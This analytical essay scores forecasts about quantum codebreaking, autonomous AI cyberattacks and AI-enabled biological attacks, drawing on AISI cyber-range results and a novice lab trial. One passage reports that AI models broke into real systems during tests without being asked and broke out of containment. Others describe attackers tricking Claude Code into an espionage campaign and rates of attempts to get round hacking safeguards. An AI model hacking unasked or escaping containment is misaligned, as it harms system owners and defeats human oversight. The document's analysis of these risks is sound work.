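Gidney saw no way to break RSA-2048 with only 100,000 qubits under the same hardware assumptions. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) got down to that number by changing the assumptions. Its design uses more efficient error correction but needs many more connections between qubits, including distant ones. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, this design would take nearly a month to break RSA-2048 and could be harder to build than a larger, simpler machine. The same researchers estimate that half a million qubits in a simpler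 layout could break the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin. In *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, Shaw therefore expects elliptic-curve encryption to be vulnerable much earlier than RSA-2048 and thinks it is a mistake to focus on RSA-2048.

Existing machines are far smaller. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* put those with suitable error rates at roughly 100 to 1,000 physical qubits in May 2025. Hardware has improved, and Google's Willow chip has stored a logical qubit for more than twice as long as its best physical qubit lasted. By mid-2026 the best machines had dozens of logical qubits, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Cryptographically Relevant Quantum Computer (CRQC)*, while Gidney's method needs 1,400. But a forecaster who had tracked only hardware since 2019 would have missed the 20-fold reduction in the number of physical qubits required,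 which came from better theory.

### Scoring the 2026 forecast

As of early December 2026, no quantum computer is publicly known to have broken RSA-2048, and none is close enough to do it by the end of the year. Mosca's one-in-seven forecast therefore gets a Brier score of (1/7)², or 0.02.

The outcome is consistent with his forecast, since an event with a one-in-seven chance will probably not happen, but it doesn't prove him right. A sceptic who had said 1% would have scored 0.0001, and the outcome favours the sceptic's forecast over his by less than 1.2 to one, which is very weak evidence.

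His 2031 forecast is a harder test. An even chance by 2031, given that nothing happened by 2026, requires a chance of about 42% over the next five years:

(1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (6/7) = 5/12

That is about 10% a year, compared with 1.4% a year from 2015 to 2026. Mosca predicted this increase in advance, so he didn't add it later to explain why no such machine had been built. But 10% a year looks high. In the 2024 survey, 18 of the 32 experts put the chance of a machine within five years below 1%, and the upper estimate of the average was only 14%.

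### Mosca's rule

Mosca also devised a rule for deciding when to change encryption without waiting for the machine. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to switch, and z the years until someone can break the old encryption. An organisation should act now if:

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital starts switching to quantum-resistant encryption in 2026. The switch takes six years, its records must stay secret for 20, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12, in 2038. Since 20 + 6 is more than 12, the hospital is already too late to protect all its records. Records sent in 2026 must stay secret until 2046, so a spy who stored them could read them for the last eight years of that period. Records sent with the old encryption in 2032, just before the switch ends, would be exposed for 14 years. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would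 have had to finish switching by 2018.

The rule is weak because nobody knows z. This hardly matters to the hospital, which should start now if the machine will arrive at any time before 2052. The date matters more to a shop that needs to protect card details for only three years. With the same six-year switch, the shop can wait a little if the machine will arrive in 2038, but not if it will arrive in 2033.

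Switching to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers, is slow because encryption is built into so many products and systems. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) predicted that new standards would arrive within five years but that the full switch would take decades, more time than experts believed was available. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the first standards in 2024, within the predicted five years.

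Governments have since set deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant encryption. The European Union wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish by the end of 2030, and Canada wants its high-priority federal systems switched by the end of 2031, the same year as the American deadline. A NIST draft proposed discouraging the old algorithms after 2030 and banning them after 2035. Gidney supports those dates even though he doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, because, he says, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

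A successful switch to new encryption may make the forecasts look worse by delaying the machine they predict. Klaus Mølmer, a physicist in the 2024 survey, noted that governments will have less reason to pay for a codebreaking machine once everyone has changed their encryption.

### The December 2026 announcement

The surveys concerned quantum computers, but in 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped researchers find better attacks on two algorithms. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share one secret key. Neither attack affected systems in use.

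The next discovery did concern systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing models they had not yet released when they discovered, independently, that some of the internet's cryptography has mathematical weaknesses. On 2 December the NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI explained that their findings had prompted the advice.

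Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were moving their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and they have restricted access to the findings. The *Financial Times* reported that the work does not break RSA-2048.

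This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how urgent the problem is. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written after the July attacks, the cryptographer Matthew Green noted that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, while a partial one may need expert scrutiny. Outsiders can do neither with the December findings. George Smith had a similar complaint about the Pentagon's unpublished proof that it could take down the power grid, but there are better reasons to accept secrecy in this case. Two rival companies found weaknesses independently, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed the discovery. Publishing the methods now would help attackers before most organisations could protect themselves. The companies admit that laboratories outside America are doing such research, so someone else may find the same weaknesses.

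Governments began switching algorithms because of quantum computers, but the switch also helps here, because the NIST standards rely on different mathematics that does not share these weaknesses. This is partly luck, since the attack on HAWK shows that AI can also find flaws in cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because engineers are already replacing the old algorithms and can test the new ones more thoroughly. He made an exception for a future in which AI undermines all the mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on.

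The discovery also changes how to use Mosca's rule, because z has to be the time until anyone can break the old encryption by any method. If the hospital uses one of the affected algorithms and an attacker learns to exploit the weakness in 2029, the attacker can read the hospital's stored records nine years before the quantum computer arrives. The experts were asked about RSA-2048 and quantum computers, so the hospital could not foresee this from their answers, even if all of them were well calibrated.

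## Forecasts of AI that hacks on its own

Finding a flaw in cryptography or ordinary software is only one part of a cyberattack. The attacker also has to choose a target, get in, move through the network and steal or damage something, and until recently people made nearly all of those decisions. Experts have tried for about a decade to predict when software will carry out entire attacks on its own. Most warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor came too early or had no date, but the clearest forecast about automated hacking, which British officials made in 2025, may prove too cautious.

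### A contest and a report

In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems competed for most of a day without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies. Mayhem, a system from a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, won the $2 million first prize.

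The contest led people to expect that machines would one day find and fix flaws in seconds rather than months, and perhaps attack just as quickly. DARPA wisely presented it as a proof of principle rather than a dated forecast. The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system written for the contest, and Mayhem finished last in a competition against human teams that same week.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues considered only techniques that already existed in some form or were plausible within five years, or by early 2023. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper by doing work that had needed skilled people, and so to make attacks more frequent and more precise. Their examples included automated phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) and hacking software that adapts to its victim's defences.

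The 2018 report gave no probabilities, and a claim that something is "plausible" is almost impossible to refute. AI-written phishing arrived roughly on time. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI could already write convincing messages without the mistakes that often reveal a fraud. Automated hacking took longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Anyone who took the 2018 report to mean that AI would be hacking on its own in 2023 was about three years early.

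### "Unlikely to 2027"

In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that more advanced uses of AI in hacking were unlikely before 2025. The forecast was vague, but it seems to have been right. No model could complete an expert-level task in AISI's tests until April 2025. "Unlikely" means a 25–35% probability on the British scale, so the forecast has a Brier score between 0.06 and 0.12.

In May 2025 the NCSC published a longer-range forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The agency judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027", so its analysts thought there was roughly a three-in-ten chance of it. But they wrote in the next sentence that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", without a probability word, so someone who remembered only that sentence would have thought they were nearly certain.

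They also judged that skilled attackers would almost certainly keep trying to automate parts of an attack, and that more kinds of attacker were highly likely to gain AI tools. They added that "technical surprise is likely", which on their scale means a 55–75% chance. This warning was sensible but is too vague to score, and it lets anyone defending the main forecast claim credit whether or not that forecast comes true.

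The main forecast is also ambiguous. "To 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year. "Advanced" is undefined, and "development" could mean that a laboratory has built such a system or that attackers have one. A reasonable test is whether an AI system, given only a goal, can get through a well-protected network without a person making any decisions.

### Spying with a few human decisions

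Four months after the forecast, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed this with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had tricked Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

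Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. The AI made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as stolen secrets, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This case did not contradict the NCSC's forecast, because people were still in charge. They were doing very little, though, and the forecast period had more than a year left. Only Anthropic has the records, so outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure. The company has an interest in making its models look capable, but it gains less from announcing that spies used one of them.

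### A trend that kept speeding up

AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Using a set of self-contained hacking problems, it estimates how long a task a model can complete 80% of the time. It estimated 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The change may look small, but it makes a big difference to a forecast. Going from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day (480 minutes) takes almost five doublings:

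log₂(480 ÷ 16) ≈ 4.9

Counting from Sonnet 4.5, a model would reach eight-hour tasks in early 2029 if the length of task that models can complete doubled every eight months, and in late summer 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached them about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. It completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

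Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had few human completion times for them. Experts had timed just over a third of the whole set, and the other lengths were estimates. The institute also limited how much computing each model could use, which made the models look weaker than they were. But the trend seems solid. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI's calculation from the results of METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work, gave 4.2 months.

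The NCSC's analysts had neither estimate when they wrote in May 2025. Even the slower one came six months later.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

Self-contained tasks test single skills, so AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test whole attacks. The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company, requires 32 steps, from first scouting the network to fully controlling it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks.

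These ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders, and the models started with network access and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

| Date | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
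| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| By June 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| By June 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (includes industrial systems) | 3 of 10 |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
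| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

(The dates are those of the published results.)

### Was Mythos overhyped?

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix their software first, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and their arguments were partly right. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighs those arguments against the public evidence.

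One argument was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and its release caused no disaster. Epoch AI, a research group, found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploiting known flaws, into one index. On that index, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The lack of a disaster is also weak evidence of what the models can do.

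The sceptics had a better case on finding unknown flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools. AISLE, a start-up, said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it.

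Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were spending far more on looking for flaws, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, but was uncertain whether it was better at finding them.

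The sceptics' partial success doesn't support the NCSC's forecast. If older models could already find flaws well, one of the capabilities needed for an automated attack existed even earlier than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

### The hardest range

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route to the goal planted by its designers, so a model had to find one they didn't know about.

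AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, with no help beyond being given a goal. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

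Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this one network. If the model's true success rate were below 78%, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because the test was easier than a real attack in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.
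- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most companies rely on.
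- The goal was narrow, to obtain one administrator's credentials.

The lack of defenders may matter most. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of its tests of avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the newer model was much better at breaking into systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

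That seems to contradict AISI, which called Zero Energy hardened. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations set different standards, since "hardened", like "advanced", has no agreed definition. OpenAI also uses the word in defining its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, among other things, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. That ability is close to what the NCSC had called unlikely. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating, and AISI said its own results supported that rating.

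### Crime and espionage in 2026

Real attackers also relied on AI much more in 2026, though usually on weaker models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine's government or its drones. The group automated much of its work, and its AI agents rebuilt its tools whenever security products detected them. This closely resembles the hypothetical adaptive hacking in the 2018 report. In another case, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

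People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic found no hacking with its Mythos-class models, which have extra safeguards. Anthropic can see only how people use its own products, so its cases are an unknown fraction of the total.

A single attacker could now do what used to take a team. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes a campaign in early 2026 in which one person reportedly used AI to help break into nine Mexican government organisations and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. In January 2024, the NCSC expected that over the next two years AI would not help novices move through a network after breaking in, but that period ended just as such cases were appearing.

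In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software companies were fixing flaws at a record rate three months later, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

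The rise may now have begun. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Five months after the Five Eyes warning, attacks were faster and cheaper but used familiar methods. The known damage is mostly stolen data and extortion, nothing like a cyber Pearl Harbor.

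Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems during security tests without being asked to, in most cases by basic means. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes AI breaking into systems and AI breaking out of systems meant to contain it, both of which have happened, from full escape, which has not. His main example is an attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents involved fewer human decisions than the Chinese espionage did, but they were accidents rather than the work of a hostile group.

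### Has the 2025 forecast failed?

The answer depends on the stage that the forecast was about.

| Stage | Record by early December 2026 | The forecast at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Two models took over a hardened test network without help | Wrong |
| Access | Developers and government testers have such models, and no hostile group is known to | Undecided |
| Use | In the known attacks by hostile groups, people chose the targets | Right so far |
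| Harm | No known damage from a fully automated, advanced attack | Right so far |

Even the first row is open to dispute, because an attack on a network without human defenders may not count as "advanced". But the models had to do original security research to get through, and the analysts did not specify that the network must have a live security team.

If the forecast was about whether the capability would be demonstrated, its Brier score is between 0.42 and 0.56, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. One such result would not be a serious mark against the analysts, though the outcome would have been about twice as likely under a 60% forecast as under theirs.

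However, the forecast is more naturally read as being about access, because the NCSC was writing about the threat from attackers and its next sentence was about what skilled attackers would need. On that reading, the forecast has not failed. If "to 2027" means the start of the year, only four weeks remain and the forecast will probably hold.

The end of 2027 is a much harder deadline. Hostile groups could get such a model by misusing a commercial one or by waiting for a free one. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round hacking safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But a complete attack needs many answers, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts.

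Waiting may be a more reliable way to test the forecast. In April 2026 IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. Anyone can download many of the Chinese models and remove their safeguards. If the gap stays the same and applies to hacking, a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, would be available in about June 2027. Any capable group would then have another six months to try to prove the forecast wrong.

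The analysts did better with their other judgements, in which they correctly predicted the direction of change but underestimated its speed. They were almost certain that AI would shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it. According to data that IAPS cites, the average time fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026, although AI may not be the only cause. They also thought it highly likely that AI would improve familiar methods of attack rather than create new ones, which matches what the NCSC saw in November 2026.

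### The next deadline

The NCSC later made a bolder forecast in its November 2026 announcement, *Cyber chief*, which warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the agency called AI-powered malware "highly likely", which means a probability of 80–90%. If no such attack comes by the deadline, the forecast's Brier score will be between 0.64 and 0.81.

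This forecast should be fairly easy to check because it is about use, but the term "AI-powered" is a weak point. In May 2025 the NCSC was already almost certain that attackers were using AI to write basic malware, so if a few lines of AI-written code are enough to count, the forecast can hardly fail. It would be much more informative if it covered only attacks that interrupt an essential service for at least a day and use malware that an AI system directs during the attack.

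## The 2023 warning that AI would enable biological attacks in two to three years

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee that in two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. That meant between July 2025 and July 2026. His warning is the best-known forecast about AI and biology, and it was much bolder than British officials' forecasts about AI and hacking, which may have been too cautious.

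### What Amodei told the Senate

Some steps in making a biological weapon take expertise that people can't get from Google or a textbook. Anthropic spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether AI could supply it. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) reported that existing models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that models would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

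Much of the reporting left the condition out. The Washington Times (2023) gave the two-to-three-year forecast without it, and IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* shortened the period to "as little as two years". The omission is understandable, because Amodei also left the condition out of his spoken statement, according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2023). The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had already said at the hearing that several witnesses "put the timeline at two years" and that it might be shorter.

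Amodei called his method "a straightforward extrapolation". He said that the power of an AI system depends roughly on three things multiplied together. The number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, those rates give growth of between 5.7 and 20 times a year. Over the forecast period, that compounds to between 32 times (two years at the low rate) and 8,000 times (three years at the high rate).

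That forecast covers what goes into AI, but it doesn't show how much more power a model needs before it can guide a beginner through laboratory work. Anthropic's six-month study may have connected the two, but Amodei described it only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing, so outsiders could not check the main step in the argument.

Amodei had a business interest in making AI sound powerful. But he also asked for compulsory safety tests, which he admitted might substantially slow the whole industry.

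His warning can't be given a Brier score because "substantial risk" doesn't specify a probability. If he meant 30% and the event didn't happen, the score would be 0.09, but a senator who understood him to mean 70% would calculate 0.49 for the same outcome.

The forecast was conditional on a lack of guardrails, and leading AI companies did add them, so a strict scorer could call it void. But researchers can test the models with the guardrails switched off, which makes the warning easier to check than most conditional forecasts.

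The 2023 warning was at least more specific than some others. In *Alstott Testimony*, Alstott told another Senate committee that existing models could already assist terrorists and other non-state groups with biological attacks that would cause pandemics. The word "assist" makes this a very weak claim, because a library could also assist with such an attack.

### The first tests found little

RAND and OpenAI ran two of the earliest experiments and published the results in early 2024. RAND, an American research organisation, had teams plan a biological attack with or without AI and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, questions about creating a biological threat. Those who had GPT-4 as well as the internet were slightly more accurate, but the difference could have been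 due to chance, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but they could not refute a forecast about models two years later. Both experiments also tested written answers rather than laboratory work. In December 2024, almost a year and a half after the hearing, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that research on the subject was still young and often speculative.

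### A test that AI passed early

The Virology Capabilities Test, a harder test released in 2025, covers how to carry out laboratory methods and troubleshoot experiments. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. The version described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Experts scored 21.1% on the other 107. The test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, but a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through the whole process of making a weapon.

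The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and improve forecasts, used this test in a 2025 survey. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI could do various things. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

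| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If these yearly chances stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the 0.3% yearly rate and about 14% at the 1.5% rate.

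In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then gave the test to five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best of them by April 2025. The median forecast was at least five years too late for an ability that already existed, or nearly did, when the respondents answered.

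We can't safely conclude that the yearly risk had risen to 1.5%, because some of the experts' numbers are odd. Their median estimate was 1.5% if AI achieved a high test score, but 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make a living flu virus. The medians are uncertain, so the small gap between them means little, but the second figure should be far higher than the first because it describes a much more direct threat. The experts seem to have assumed that a model with the high test score would also be very useful in a laboratory.

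Later forecasts do not seem to reflect that assumption. Months after o3 passed the test, the institute asked a different panel about 2028, using a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The median was again 0.3%. The new panel either did not know about the test result or did not think it mattered much.

The estimate for safeguards is encouraging, since they would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But it relies on the demanding assumptions that companies keep their best models closed and make them hard to trick, and that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

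### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, just as the two-year mark passed, a non-profit called Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, the model that had matched the top virologists.

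The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial tested almost exactly the case of AI without guardrails that Amodei had described.

Each participant worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks imitated parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to request. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

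Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference of one person is too small to show which group did better.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

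The other results lean towards a modest benefit:

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three main tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The cell result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants but met it among regular attenders. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier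 AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the trial provides "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems right for the models of 2025.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed with the cells.

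The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could work only during the sessions and had eight weeks, while a determined person might take a year.

### What the forecasters expected

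Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts with the actual results.

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
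| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The forecast of 12% for people without AI was reasonable. If each of the 76 had a 12% chance of success, five or fewer would succeed about 9% of the time. The forecast of 27% for people with AI was much worse. If each of the 77 had a 27% chance, four or fewer would succeed about one time in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen only about one time in 300.

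The virologists did worst, mostly because they thought 30% of beginners could do the work with the internet alone, without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Their error about AI's effect was smaller. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

The ranking of the groups is uncertain. There were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups stayed in the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples.

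Three months later, 65 of the forecasters, now knowing the trial's results, reconsidered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was sensible because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and a trial of beginners provides little evidence about either accidents or trained attackers.

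The forecasters also said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, and found that the models had often given them bad advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They offered this as another explanation for the trial's result, besides the obvious one that beginners lack tacit knowledge.

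They focused on the DNA task, which began with choosing materials, a step people could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI had requested the right materials and 12 went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those.

| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | People |
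|---|---|
| Started in this group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded, which is 41% of that group and 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues say newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit.

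This is a weakness in the tacit-knowledge explanation, but better advice on this one task would not have made the forecasts accurate. Suppose the other 31 people who requested materials had also had a workable plan and had succeeded at the same 41% rate. About 25 people would then have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If a third of them had finished all three main tasks, as four of the 12 did, about eight of the 77 would have succeeded, or 11%. That is twice the actual rate but well below the 27% that forecasters expected. Even 11% may be too high, because the people who found the right plan in 2025 were probably more able than those who didn't.

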